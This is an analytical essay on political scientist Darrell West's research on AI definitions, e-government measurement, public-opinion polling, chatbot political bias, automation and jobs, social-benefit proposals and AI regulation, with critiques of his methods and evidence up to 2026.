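# Darrell West on automation, artificial intelligence policy and US governance

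## West's career and the evidence he works from

Darrell M. West is an American political scientist who studies how new technology affects government, work and politics, and how government should respond. He earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1981 and built his academic career at Brown University, where he held a chair in political science and public policy and directed the Taubman Center for Public Policy from 2000 to 2008. He then moved to the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington that depends on donors and leaves the conclusions of each publication to its authors. There he ran the Governance Studies program as vice president and was founding director of the Center for Technology Innovation, which works on US and international technology policy. According to his Brookings staff profile, *Darrell M. West*, he is now a senior fellow in the Center.

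Nicol Turner Lee now directs the Center. She and West still write together, and Brookings published their latest joint piece on November 4, 2026. West is also co-editor-in-chief of TechTank, the Center's blog and podcast. Cato Unbound's *Darrell M. West*, a contributor's note from his years as vice president, names him alone as editor. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative is a separate Brookings research program on governing AI and related technologies. Elham Tabassi directs it, as she and her colleagues say in the Brookings podcast episode *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical*. West writes about the same subjects, but his profile lists no post in the Initiative.

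West began writing about AI fairly late. *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West* lists his publications back to 2009, and the early ones deal with mobile phones, health records, schools and innovation policy. He published a paper on robots and jobs in 2015, and from 2018 he wrote about AI nearly every year. Most of this work ends with advice to presidents, Congress or the states, so two legal terms recur in it. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, so one act of Congress can cancel rules that many states have passed.

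### What he means by artificial intelligence

West has used the same definition of AI for years. West (2015), in *What happens if robots take the jobs?*, described AI as machines that respond to stimulation in the way humans traditionally would, "given the human capacity for contemplation, judgment and intention." The wording comes from a 2013 article by two Indian engineers, Shukla Shubhendu and Jaiswal Vijay. West used it again with John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. West and Allen (2018), in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, presented it as what people generally take AI to mean, though one little-known paper is weak support for that claim. West and Allen (2020), in *What Is AI?*, the opening chapter of their book *Turning Point*, credited the engineers by name.

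The two joint works also derive three qualities from the definition. Intentionality means that a system acts on live data instead of giving a fixed mechanical response. Intelligence means that it finds patterns in data and uses them to make decisions. Adaptability means that it adjusts as conditions change, as when one self-driving car receives data about a pothole from another.

It is hard to see how intentionality applies to one of West's examples, a building system that senses whether anyone is in the room and adjusts the heating. In his 2018 Brookings essay *What is artificial intelligence?*, West wrote that humans design these algorithms "with intentionality," which attributes the intention to the maker rather than the machine. That reading is more defensible, and it fits his arguments elsewhere. When he and Allen discuss software that assigns pupils to schools, they ask who decided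 how much living nearby should count. In a segregated city, giving neighborhood a heavy weight deepens segregation, and they point out that the people setting such weights are often programmers with no training in settling disputes over values.

The definition is also broad enough to cover stock-trading software, chatbots and driverless cars, so West needs a further distinction to separate these from the machines of science fiction. A glossary that he and Allen updated for Brookings in October 2021 defines narrow AI as AI that performs one task or a small set of tasks well but cannot apply what it has learned to others. For example, a program that spots fraudulent payments cannot pick a school. General AI would handle a wide variety of tasks and switch among them as people do. They wrote that general AI did not exist and that experts disagreed over whether it would take 50 years, 100 years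 or longer.

That part was soon outdated, because thirteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that uses a single model to write essays, summarize research and answer questions on almost any subject. It does not fit the description of narrow AI, whether or not it counts as general AI. The glossary also conflates general AI with superhuman AI by describing general AI as exceeding human capabilities. A machine could match people across many tasks without surpassing them, and a policy written for one case may not suit the other.

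### Counting what government websites offer

West's first large measurement project concerned e-government, the delivery of public information and services over the internet. At Brown, he and his assistants visited the websites of state and federal agencies and, in a parallel project, of governments abroad, and checked each site against a fixed list of features. These included publications, databases, a privacy policy, access for disabled visitors, and services that could be completed online, such as renewing a license. Each site received a score out of 100 based on these checks, and the published rankings ordered governments by the average score of their sites.

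This method is useful because two people looking at the same site will mostly record the same thing, and because it can be repeated every year. But it only measures what a site offers. An agency earns credit for posting a privacy policy whether or not it follows the policy, and for an online form whether or not anybody fills it in. The researcher also decides how many points each feature is worth, and changing those points can reverse the ranking of two governments even if neither has changed its websites.

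In *Digital Government* (2005), West used the scores alongside opinion surveys, budget figures and a test of whether agencies answered their email. He concluded that the internet could in principle transform government, but that change had come in small steps because political, social and economic constraints kept officials from making full use of the technology. The American Political Science Association gave the book its Don K. Price award for the best book on technology, and in 2014 *Public Administration Review* named his article "E-Government and the Transformation of Service Delivery and Citizen Attitudes" one of its 75 most influential since 1940. These honors show that other scholars used the work, but they do not settle whether counting features is a good way to measure government.

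West's best-documented research showed how long organizations can take to change after a device becomes available. That finding is in tension with his later writing. In 2015 he described robots and AI as already here and "transforming human life," and most of his evidence was a catalog of new devices.

### Asking the public through Google

At Brookings, West moved from studying websites to studying public opinion. He oversaw a series of short online polls in 2018. Brookings' *Public opinion surveys on AI and emerging technologies* shows that the series continued into July 2019, by which time the polls covered manufacturing and online shopping. All four polls below used Google Surveys, which Google provided for free.

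Google paid newspapers and other publishers to carry the tool's questionnaires on their sites. Google told customers that a survey temporarily blocked part of the page the visitor wanted to read. Software guessed the visitor's age and gender from the kinds of websites they had visited, and their location from their internet address. West's team then weighted the answers by gender, age and region to match Census Bureau figures for American internet users.

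| Subject | Dates (2018) | Respondents | Main result | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | May 9–11 | 1,535 | 14% very positive, 27% somewhat positive, 23% not very positive | 36% |
| Robots | June 4–6 | 2,021 | 61% uncomfortable, 16% comfortable | 23% |
| Driverless cars | July 8–10 | 2,066 | 61% unlikely to ride in one, 21% likely | 18% |
| Facial recognition | September 23–27 | 2,000 | 42% think it invades their privacy, 28% do not | 30% |

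These figures may not represent the country accurately. West defended the tool by citing a 2012 Pew Research Center test that compared 43 results from Google's tool with results from Pew's own telephone polls. He quoted the median difference, about three percentage points, but left out the average, which was six because the two methods disagreed by between 10 and 21 points on several questions. Pew also warned that such a sample has no meaningful margin of error, since not every internet user has a known chance of being in it. Google guessed gender correctly for 75 percent of the people Pew checked, but put only about 44 percent in the right age bracket. Those age errors matter when a poll is weighted by age. In the facial recognition survey, people aged 18 to 24 made up 6.3 percent of the sample and 13.9 percent of the target population, so each of them had to count roughly double.

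He also cited *Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys*, a 2016 article by political scientists at Rice University. They repeated well-known experiments on the platform and found effects in the usual direction each time. This supports using the platform to compare how two groups respond to different wordings. But it is little evidence that the platform gives accurate national percentages, such as the 42 percent West reported.

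The wording causes further problems. In the AI poll, which Brookings published with its full questionnaire, respondents could say they were very positive, somewhat positive or not very positive, but had no negative or neutral option. Anyone who disliked AI had to choose "not very positive" or give no opinion, and the 36 percent who gave no opinion probably include some of these people. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* offered both opposition and a middle position. In that survey, 41 percent supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it, 28 percent neither supported nor opposed it, and only 10 percent said they did not know. The two questions differ in more than their answer options, but the gap between 10 and 36 percent is a reason to be wary of treating West's figure as plain ignorance.

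Other results in the same poll are more useful because people could pick a side. Forty-two percent wanted government to regulate AI and 17 percent did not. Forty-nine percent expected AI to reduce their privacy and 5 percent expected AI to increase it. Thirty-two percent thought AI threatens human beings and 24 percent did not. Even on these questions, between a third and nearly half of the sample declined to answer.

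In the robot poll, 61 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with robots, yet 61 percent were also unworried about them. The Brookings article puts the worried share at 29 percent, but the answers printed beneath it add up to 17, and only 17 brings the total to 100. Respondents may have found robots unpleasant without fearing them. The order of the answers could also explain the result. "Very uncomfortable" is listed first for one question and drew 41 percent, and "very unworried" is listed first for the other and drew 40. If the options appeared on screen in that order, people clicking the top one to get back to their article would produce this pattern. The facial recognition poll is some evidence against this, since "definitely yes" was listed below "definitely no" and still drew more answers on privacy.

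West went beyond reporting percentages on driverless cars and drew conclusions about their cause. A few months after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, he suggested that recent deaths had made people nervous. His evidence was that other organizations' polls had found more enthusiasm. But Brookings compared his July result, 20 percent favorable to the cars, with a Morning Consult poll from late March and early April that found 32 percent favorable, soon after the Arizona death. Differences in the polls' methods could explain the gap as easily as a change in opinion.

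West also told respondents that about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year and asked whether driverless cars would reduce accidents. Twenty-three percent thought so. After he told them that human error plays a part in 90 percent of accidents, 27 percent did. He concluded that favorable facts do not move many people. To know that, he would have needed a second group who answered without hearing the facts, and he had none, although comparing groups is the platform's strength.

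Brookings reported that in West's facial recognition poll, 50 percent wanted limits on police use of the software and 26 percent opposed them. Within a month, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2018), a civil liberties group campaigning against face surveillance, was citing the survey as proof that most of the country agreed with it. In December the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology policy group skeptical of such limits, polled 3,151 internet users and announced the opposite finding. Only 26 percent said government should *strictly* limit the technology, and even fewer supported strict limits if public safety would suffer. Both results could be accurate, because many people want some limits but not strict ones. In West's own poll, 35 percent wanted the software regulated "very much" and 34 percent wanted it regulated "somewhat."

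The Pew Research Center (2026) polled 3,488 adults from its standing panel in late June 2026, which gives a sense of how opinion has moved since West's 2018 poll. The margin of error was 1.8 points, and Pew rotated the order of the main answers. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally. Seventy-one percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and 5 percent expected more. In West's poll, 38 percent expected fewer jobs and 12 percent expected more.

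The jump from 38 to 71 percent overstates the change, because 37 percent of West's respondents gave no answer on jobs, while only 15 percent of Pew's gave none or were unsure. Among those who took a view, about 60 percent expected fewer jobs in 2018 and 83 percent in 2026. Differences in sample and wording may explain part of the remaining gap. Pew's own surveys are firmer evidence of a trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share expecting fewer jobs was 64 percent in 2024, compared with 71 percent in 2026, and that among adults under 30 it rose from 61 to 73 percent over the same two years. West's polls showed the direction of public feeling early but are too rough to show how fast it grew. He returned to the subject in 2025, when he forecast a backlash against AI.

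### Four questions for ChatGPT and Bard

In March 2023, soon after Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, West compared how Bard and ChatGPT handled subjects in the news, since he expected their answers to shape public opinion. He asked each chatbot whether Russia should have invaded Ukraine in 2022, whether Congress should ban TikTok, and for its assessment of Donald Trump and of Joe Biden. Brookings' *Comparing Google Bard with OpenAI's ChatGPT on political bias, facts, and morality* prints the four questions and the full replies.

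Bard called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a mistake and a violation of international law. ChatGPT did not take sides and recommended diplomacy, which in West's view failed to hold Russia responsible. Neither chatbot took a position on banning TikTok. Bard focused on the economic cost of a ban, and ChatGPT on Trump's attempt to impose one in 2020. ChatGPT's reply about Trump covered his tax reform, Supreme Court appointments, both impeachments and the January 6 riot, while Bard's was three sentences describing him as a polarizing figure. Bard called Biden's first year a mixed bag and repeatedly mentioned his low approval ratings. ChatGPT listed Biden's offices and policies without evaluating his performance.

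West was right that choosing which facts to include is a judgment, and that a neutral tone does not guarantee a neutral effect. But his exercise is a weak measure of political bias, because these programs can word a reply differently each time and he took only one reply to each question. Bard displayed three versions of every answer, and he used only the first. Comparing all three would have given him some idea of how much of the contrast was due to chance.

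West also did not define in advance what would count as bias. ChatGPT began all four replies by disclaiming any opinion, which looks more like a company policy on controversial topics than a leaning toward one side, so the question about Ukraine mostly detects that policy. Without a scoring rule, the result also depends on West's impression of the replies, and his employer, Brookings, took money from one of the two companies. Brookings disclosed under the article that Google is a general donor and stated that the findings were West's alone.

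West named accuracy as one of his standards and judged both tools to be factual. He did not mention that Bard's reply, produced more than two years after Trump left office, described Trump as having served as president "since 2017."

Another Brookings article, *The politics of AI*, came closer to a proper test. The researchers asked ChatGPT in separate queries whether Biden and Trump had been good presidents. Both replies began by claiming neutrality, but only the one about Biden then listed notable accomplishments. The researchers then gave ChatGPT a series of political assertions, telling it each time to consider only facts. Matched questions like these reveal differences in treatment, and repeating a long enough series can show whether the differences are systematic. West's four questions show how two products behaved in the spring of 2023. Google has since renamed one of them Gemini and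 rebuilt it several times.

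## Automation, jobs and social benefits

In his October 2015 paper on robots and jobs, West asked how Americans would get health care and pensions if employers needed far fewer workers. He argued that new machines let firms produce as much with fewer people. Most working-age Americans get health insurance and retirement savings through a full-time job, and even Social Security, the public pension, depends on a record of paid work. Someone who is out of work for years loses both wages and benefits. West concluded that the country must separate benefits from jobs and rewrite the social contract, his term for the arrangement that ties work to income, health care and pensions.

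The link between jobs and benefits is the strongest part of West's argument. A worker who loses employer health insurance has the same problem whether she lost her job to a robot, a recession or a bad manager, so the case for portable benefits does not depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. West nevertheless included one. He began by asking what would happen if society needed fewer workers, but in the closing pages he wrote that "we will not need all the workers that we have" and that technology would make the surplus workers unemployable.

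Two of West's examples show that a firm can grow without hiring, which is a different problem from layoffs. Neither company had cut its staff. Google was worth $370 billion with about 55,000 employees, less than a tenth of AT&T's workforce in the 1960s. A business owner he knew had increased revenue from $100 million to $250 million while keeping the same 500 workers.

### The forecasts and the economists who doubted them

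The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the US economy would add 15.6 million jobs between 2012 and 2022, about a third of them in health care and social assistance, and that manufacturing would lose 550,000. West thought these projections understated the disruption because they made few assumptions about new technology. That makes the projections less certain, but it doesn't show that job growth would be lower. He also understated the projected growth by equating it with about 0.5 percent a year. At that rate, adding 15.6 million jobs in ten years would require a starting workforce of about 300 million, roughly twice the actual one. He seems to have confused growth in the number of people available for work with growth in jobs.

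West also cited a bleaker estimate from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, Oxford researchers who in 2013 scored 702 occupations by how likely they were to be automated. Telemarketers and tax preparers were near the top, and oral surgeons and dietitians near the bottom. West reported that 47 percent of US workers had a high probability of seeing their jobs automated within 20 years. This figure covers the exposure of existing occupations and does not count jobs that new technology creates, so it is not directly comparable with the official figure of 15.6 million.

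West also quoted economists who disagreed with him. David Autor of MIT saw little evidence that computers explained a sudden slowdown in job creation, and Richard Freeman of Harvard doubted that technology could change enough industries fast enough to explain it. Both were discussing recent job figures in 2013, so their doubts do not rule out later losses. Robert Gordon of Northwestern was more broadly skeptical. He expected no dramatic effect on work because he thought computing had changed life less than electricity, cars and perhaps even indoor plumbing. West replied only that many other experts already saw machines replacing labor. But the 1,896 experts in the Pew survey he cited were almost evenly split, with 48 percent expecting robots and software to displace large numbers of workers.

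### What the remedies would do for one family

Suppose a warehouse worker with three children lost her job in June 2014, along with the family's health plan and her employer's pension contributions. The earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up low earnings through the tax system, was then worth up to $6,143 a year to a family with three or more children. It shrank as income rose and ran out at about $40,000 to $55,000, depending on marital status and the number of children. Her earnings from the first half of 2014 could qualify her for the credit, but she would receive it as a single refund after filing her taxes in 2015. If she found no work in 2015, she would get no credit for that year because she would have no earnings.

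West wanted to raise the income limit for the earned income tax credit (EITC) and pay the credit monthly. The maximum comes to about $512 a month, which would help with rent. But the government would have to estimate recipients' incomes before the year was over, and a recipient who found a good job in the fall might owe money back. The higher limit would help families who earn too much for the existing credit, but not people with no earnings. West did write that the EITC would have to reach more people if large numbers had no jobs. To reach people with no earnings, Congress would have to drop the earnings requirement. The credit would then be close to a basic income, and it would lose the incentive to work that attracted Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, the economists whose proposal West was following.

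West described "flexicurity," a system that offers health care, education and housing assistance to everyone, with or without a job. He considered some version of it necessary but did not estimate its cost. For health care, he pointed mostly to existing measures, including the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded insurance coverage. He wrote only that the country needed to find a way to provide pensions for people who have never worked.

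A basic income guarantee, a regular government payment that covers basic needs whether or not a person has a job, would give the mother money from the first month. West cited a Swiss proposal for $2,800 a month, more than five times the monthly value of the maximum EITC. He only considered a basic income, although the Brookings web summary of his paper lists "mandating" it among his proposals. He reported two objections, that people draw self-respect from work and that some would stop working if they were paid anyway. He answered the second by citing Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, who argued that poor people who receive unconditional cash spend it on things that improve their lives and future earnings. Kenny's evidence came from abroad and concerned cash for the poor, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a permanent income for every American. West's other answer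 was to require community work in return, such as tutoring or eldercare. That would preserve the incentive to work, but the mother would then have a public job instead of a guaranteed income.

West favored activity accounts, which would pay for workers' retraining. Workers, their employers and the government would contribute while the workers were employed, the savings would grow tax-free, and workers would keep their accounts when they changed jobs. But people with low pay and frequent gaps in employment would save the least, even though they need the training most. Retraining also only helps if workers can find jobs afterward, and West's forecast put that in doubt.

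He also favored credits for volunteering. He noted that volunteering in Britain could earn people credits for job training and help them qualify for national insurance credits. Under a similar American scheme, hours the mother spent helping at a school might count toward her benefits. Someone would have to decide which activities qualify and check the hours, and a mother of three may not have much time to volunteer. West offered profit-sharing as a longer-term option, but he admitted that it does not help people without jobs, so it would give her nothing. One version he cited offered up to $5,000 to employees earning at least $50,000, which would also exclude low-paid employees.

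### A book, a tax and a range of estimates

West (2018) expanded the argument into a book, *The future of work*. He now wanted to redefine work to include parenting, mentoring and volunteering, so that a mother, for example, could earn benefits by raising her children. *When the Robots Come*, the Richmond Fed's review of the book, reports that he proposed "citizen accounts" to hold these benefits and a "solidarity tax" on wealthy people to pay for much of the program. Other options included paid family leave, a basic income, and extending trade adjustment assistance, the federal help for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, to those who lose them to technology. The reviewer noted that West did not explicitly endorse every option. The review also pointed out that existing retraining programs have had difficulty teaching skills that stay relevant, a serious problem for a plan that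 relies heavily on lifelong learning.

The book's forecasts ran from 14 to 54 percent. West, in *Will robots and AI take your job?*, listed the studies behind them:

| Study | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 14% | Jobs that are highly automatable in 32 countries (another 32% at significant risk) |
| McKinsey, 2017 | 30% | Work activities that could be automated by 2030 |
| McKinsey, earlier | 45% | Paid activities that existing technology could automate |
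| Frey and Osborne | 47% | US workers in occupations at high risk |
| Bruegel | 54% | Jobs in the European Union at risk |

The OECD researchers got a lower figure because they looked at tasks within jobs. A machine may take over a clerk's filing while the clerk still deals with customers. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence will disrupt the future of work. Are we ready?* nevertheless applied the whole range to US workers over the next 20 years.

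West then used "the 38 percent mean of these forecasts" to predict what might happen to democracy. The five figures in the table do average exactly 38 percent, but they mix jobs with activities and Americans with Europeans, so their mean does not estimate any single quantity.

### From job loss to unrest

West makes the political half of his argument in *Megachange* (2016). In its first chapter, Brookings' *Overcoming Presentism* (2016), he defined megachange as a dramatic shift in social, economic or political life. He argued that American politics no longer moved in small steps, partly because candidates had stopped competing for centrist voters and appealed to their most committed supporters instead. His article on the book, Brookings' *Five megachanges that could transform the world*, lists robots taking jobs first among possible upheavals. In it, he warned that groups of unemployed people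 without health care or income could become a basis for unrest.

By 2018 West's warning was much starker. He wrote that if the effect on employment reached 38 percent, Western democracies could turn to authoritarian rule, as some countries did in the 1930s, and the United States would come to look like Syria or Iraq. Here he treats the share of work that machines could do as an unemployment rate. His milder scenario is easier to defend. He argued that 10 percent unemployment during the Great Recession produced the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and eventually helped elect Donald Trump, so even modest job losses can upset politics. This is only one case, however, and in *Megachange* he had attributed the rise of the European right to migration and terrorism.

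Kevin Cashman of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning Washington think tank, attacked the premise of West's book in *Book Review of Darrell M. West’s The Future of Work* (2020), published in the *Review of Keynesian Economics*. He wrote that the usual story of technological job loss works best if we assume "that politics does not exist" and that economists can predict and manage the economy. He argued that companies use the prospect of new machines to hold down wages, pressure unions and win subsidies, and that governments influence which technologies get built and who profits from them. A book that takes the technology as given and asks how society should adapt leaves out those choices.

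Taken literally, the charge is wrong. The book has chapters called "Is politics up to the task?" and "Economic and political reform," and Cashman himself lists proposals from its last part, including compulsory voting, higher taxes on the rich and the abolition of the Electoral College. But in West's account, politics mostly affects how a country copes with job loss, and rarely how many jobs it loses. An exception is in his 2015 paper, where he quotes the economist Robert Skidelsky's warning that a higher minimum wage would speed up automation by making machines relatively cheaper. If a wage law can change the pace of automation, taxes and subsidies presumably can too, but West did not explore that possibility.

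Cashman also objected that West relied on press releases, news stories and consultants' reports. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity should have been rising quickly, but it had grown very slowly for 15 years. This was good evidence against claims that the transformation had already arrived, though it could not show what later machines would do.

Cashman also complained that the book considered neither universal benefits nor a government job for anyone who needs one. West had touched on both ideas in 2015, when he discussed flexicurity and paid community work modeled on that of the 1930s. Citizen accounts are a retreat from flexicurity because people must still earn what goes into them. If the problem is that people lose their benefits when they lose their jobs, coverage that nobody has to earn is the more direct solution.

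### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (July 2025) lists West's later proposals. Some were not in the 2015 paper, including clearer rules on who counts as an independent contractor, internet access for laid-off workers, and looser job licensing where health and safety are not at stake, which he had already suggested in the 2018 book. His proposals on the questions he had raised in 2015 had become more modest.

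| Issue | 2015 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Coverage outside employment | Strong Affordable Care Act exchanges for people between jobs |
| Retirement | Provision for people outside the workforce | Workers keep employer contributions after three to six months, instead of up to six years |
| Basic income | Considered | Not on the list |
| EITC | Higher income limit, paid monthly | Paid monthly |
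| Retraining | Accounts with money from worker, employer and government | Tax-deferred accounts, tax credits for employers, public funding for college programs |
| Volunteering | Credits toward benefits | Not on the list |
| Gains from productivity | Profit-sharing | Four-day week |

The 2015 paper was about people who might never work again, while most of the 2025 list is for people moving between jobs. West wrote of "job churn," and if workers change jobs often, shorter waits for pension contributions make sense whether or not total employment falls. He did not explain why he left out basic income. If AI caused the lasting unemployment he still feared, the 2025 list would do much less than the 2015 one for people who never found another job.

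His evidence still had the weakness Cashman had identified, because he relied on warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have an interest in their products appearing powerful. That November he told CNN (2025) that people were already losing jobs to AI, and he welcomed a Senate bill that would make large companies report such losses quarterly. In June 2026 he told *The Straits Times* that the Trump administration had cut programs that teach workers new skills, in an interview reprinted in News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026).

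### What employers had done by 2026

American payroll records do not show the broad loss of jobs that West expected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. The sample covers only firms that operated throughout the period, so it probably overstates growth.

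Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, which resembles West's business owner who expanded without adding staff.

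Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France, the French central bank, reported on a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In Canada, the national statistics agency found no strong sign that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, published in November 2026. But Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, while workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job.

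None of this refutes the long-range forecasts, since Frey and Osborne's 20-year forecast runs until 2033. West anticipated part of the pattern in 2015, when he wrote that young people faced particular risks because they were at the beginning of their careers. He also worried that too few were protecting themselves by training in science, technology, engineering and math, but ten years later he told CNN that software coding was no longer a safe choice.

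Most of his remedies are designed for workers who already have jobs. A 23-year-old whom no firm will hire has no pension contributions or company health plan to take with her, and no earnings for the EITC to supplement. She could use publicly funded college retraining, but it may not teach what employers now want. In the ADP data, employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. It grew for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice, which she would normally get in a first job.

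## The rules West proposes for AI

West's remedies for job loss would help displaced workers, not restrict the technology that displaces them. In April 2018, he and John Allen proposed rules for AI itself in a report on how it was transforming the world. The report, which Amazon helped fund, made nine recommendations. Three would speed up AI development by giving researchers more access to data, increasing federal funding for unclassified research, and expanding training in AI skills. Two would improve advice and coordination through a federal advisory committee and work with state and local officials. The other four would limit harm by having governments regulate broad principles instead of specific algorithms, take complaints of bias seriously, keep humans able to oversee AI, and punish people who abuse it.

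Congress was then considering a bill that would give the advisory committee 540 days to report, but West and Allen asked for 180. According to Government Technology, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee has been preparing recommendations for the president and Congress since May 2022, four years after West and Allen's report.

The advice to regulate principles is central to West's later writing on the subject. He and Allen thought governments should decide what they want from AI and pass laws to get it, without trying to "crack open the 'black boxes'" and inspect each program. For example, Congress could hold a lender responsible for racial discrimination whether a clerk or a computer turned the customer down. The law would not need rewriting whenever the lender changed its software.

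A principle such as fairness can mean several things. Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in one group will commit another crime, and 20 of the 100 in a second group will. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and in each group 80 percent of those it flags will reoffend. This equal accuracy is one kind of fairness, but the program also wrongly flags 10 of the 50 harmless people in the first group and only 4 of the 80 in the second, so a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. If Congress only requires the program to be fair, its programmers will decide which kind of fairness counts.

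In Brookings' *Six Steps to Responsible AI in the Federal Government* (2022), West accepted that no program can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, quoting researchers who had reached that conclusion. He advised agencies to adopt codes of conduct, practical tools for staff, measurable benchmarks, technical standards, pilot projects, and a workforce that includes lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. The benchmarks matter most for fairness, because an agency has to choose a definition of it before measuring it.

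### The United States, Europe and China

West and Allen used the European Union as a warning. They wrote that its new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, severely restricted AI. They said that if regulators read it strictly, companies could not collect the data for detailed road maps, and driverless cars would "stagnate in Europe." Much of this passage came from West's 2016 Brookings report on driverless cars.

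In "How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming the World," West and John Allen overstated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by quoting a claim that it prohibits any automated decision that significantly affects a citizen. Earlier in the report, they had described it more accurately, as a right to contest such decisions and ask for a human to step in. The rule covers decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan, not driving decisions such as changing lanes.

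The competitor they feared was China, which planned to build an AI industry worth almost $150 billion by 2030 and whose companies had vast collections of faces and voices to learn from. They also called China the world's leading AI-powered surveillance state. The United States ranked eighth in the world on open data, ahead of China at 93rd, but had no national data strategy.

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for risky ones such as hiring software, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most of the act regulates uses, which is close to what West and Allen recommended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for risky uses to reduce the burden on business, which lends some support to West's worry about cost.

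West and Allen had advised against regulating individual algorithms, predicting that it would limit innovation. From 2022, China did regulate them. It issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, and made companies file details of some algorithms with the regulator. The Chinese company DeepSeek still released a model in January 2025 that rivaled leading American ones, though Chinese companies might have moved faster without these rules.

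Joe Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. States passed their own AI laws, and federal policymakers argued over whether to override them.

### One rule for everyone or one for each industry

In *Turning Point* (2020), West and Allen developed the advice about principles into a system of horizontal rules, which apply to every industry, and vertical rules, which each apply to one. West told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, that regulators should match the rule to the problem and use horizontal rules only for problems that exist in every industry.

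Privacy is West's main example of a problem that spans industries. American schools and hospitals already had significant privacy rules, but online stores and consumer apps had few. West wanted rules to cover them all because many businesses raise similar privacy issues and because weak protection in one industry exposes people in the others. A hospital's careful protection of a patient's heart readings does little for her if the company that made her watch can sell the same readings. He and Allen also wanted to regulate data sharing directly, going beyond notice and consent, the system in which a company can do almost anything once the customer clicks "agree." In 2018 they had put access to data first and complained about Europe's restrictions.

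A national privacy law has been harder to pass than West expected. Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the transcript of the book's launch, includes a prediction that Congress would pass one if Democrats won the presidency, the House and the Senate. The prediction is credited to Allen, but Allen then comes in "behind this," so the speaker was almost certainly West. Democrats held all three from January 2021 to January 2023 and passed no such law. At the same event, when the moderator asked whether policy would ever catch up with AI, West answered yes, "because it always has."

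Vertical rules work for a product with one use but are harder to apply to one used in several industries. In a 2020 question-and-answer session on Reddit, West said that oversight already followed industries, with the Department of Transportation responsible for driverless cars and the Food and Drug Administration for some medical software. ChatGPT, which came out two years after the book, gives medical advice, tutors pupils and drafts contracts, so no single agency is responsible for it. West's scheme could cover it with a horizontal rule for general-purpose models, like the one the EU adopted.

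West and Allen added several safeguards to these rules:

| Safeguard | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Organizations using publicly funded AI that affects millions of people | Describe likely harms and ways to reduce them |
| Third-party audit | Independent firms | Check whether results differ between groups |
| Annotated code | Programmers | Record important choices as they write the software |
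| Ethicists and review boards | Companies | Look for problems before a product goes on sale |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Experts working for Congress | Study new technology and advise lawmakers |
| Common standards | Specialists from several fields | Agree on solutions to shared problems |

Audits fit the 2018 principle well, because an auditor can compare a program's results for different groups without reading its code. Annotated code is a poor fit. It would also reveal little now, because a modern AI model's behavior comes mostly from its training data, not from lines written by a programmer. West and Allen themselves wrote in 2021 that people may never know exactly how AI learns from training data.

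West modeled the impact assessments on environmental impact statements, which require US agencies to study the damage a project may do but not to avoid it. As he described them at the launch, the assessments would cover only publicly funded AI, which would leave out most commercial chatbots.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, just as the internet was taking off. West blamed House Speaker Newt Gingrich for "stunningly poor judgment." In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a technology assessment team that does some of the same work.

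West's proposal on standards came closest to being adopted. He admired the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that brings experts together to solve technical problems. He thought senior officials understood digital technology too poorly and moved too slowly to restrain companies by issuing orders. In January 2023, NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, developed with companies and researchers.

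### Can companies police themselves?

In 2021, a reviewer in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, questioned the safeguards that companies would run themselves. He thought West and Allen had neglected the technology industry's economic power and political influence. He doubted that Americans would trust these companies to choose the right ethicists and asked whether executives would have to follow the ethicists' advice.

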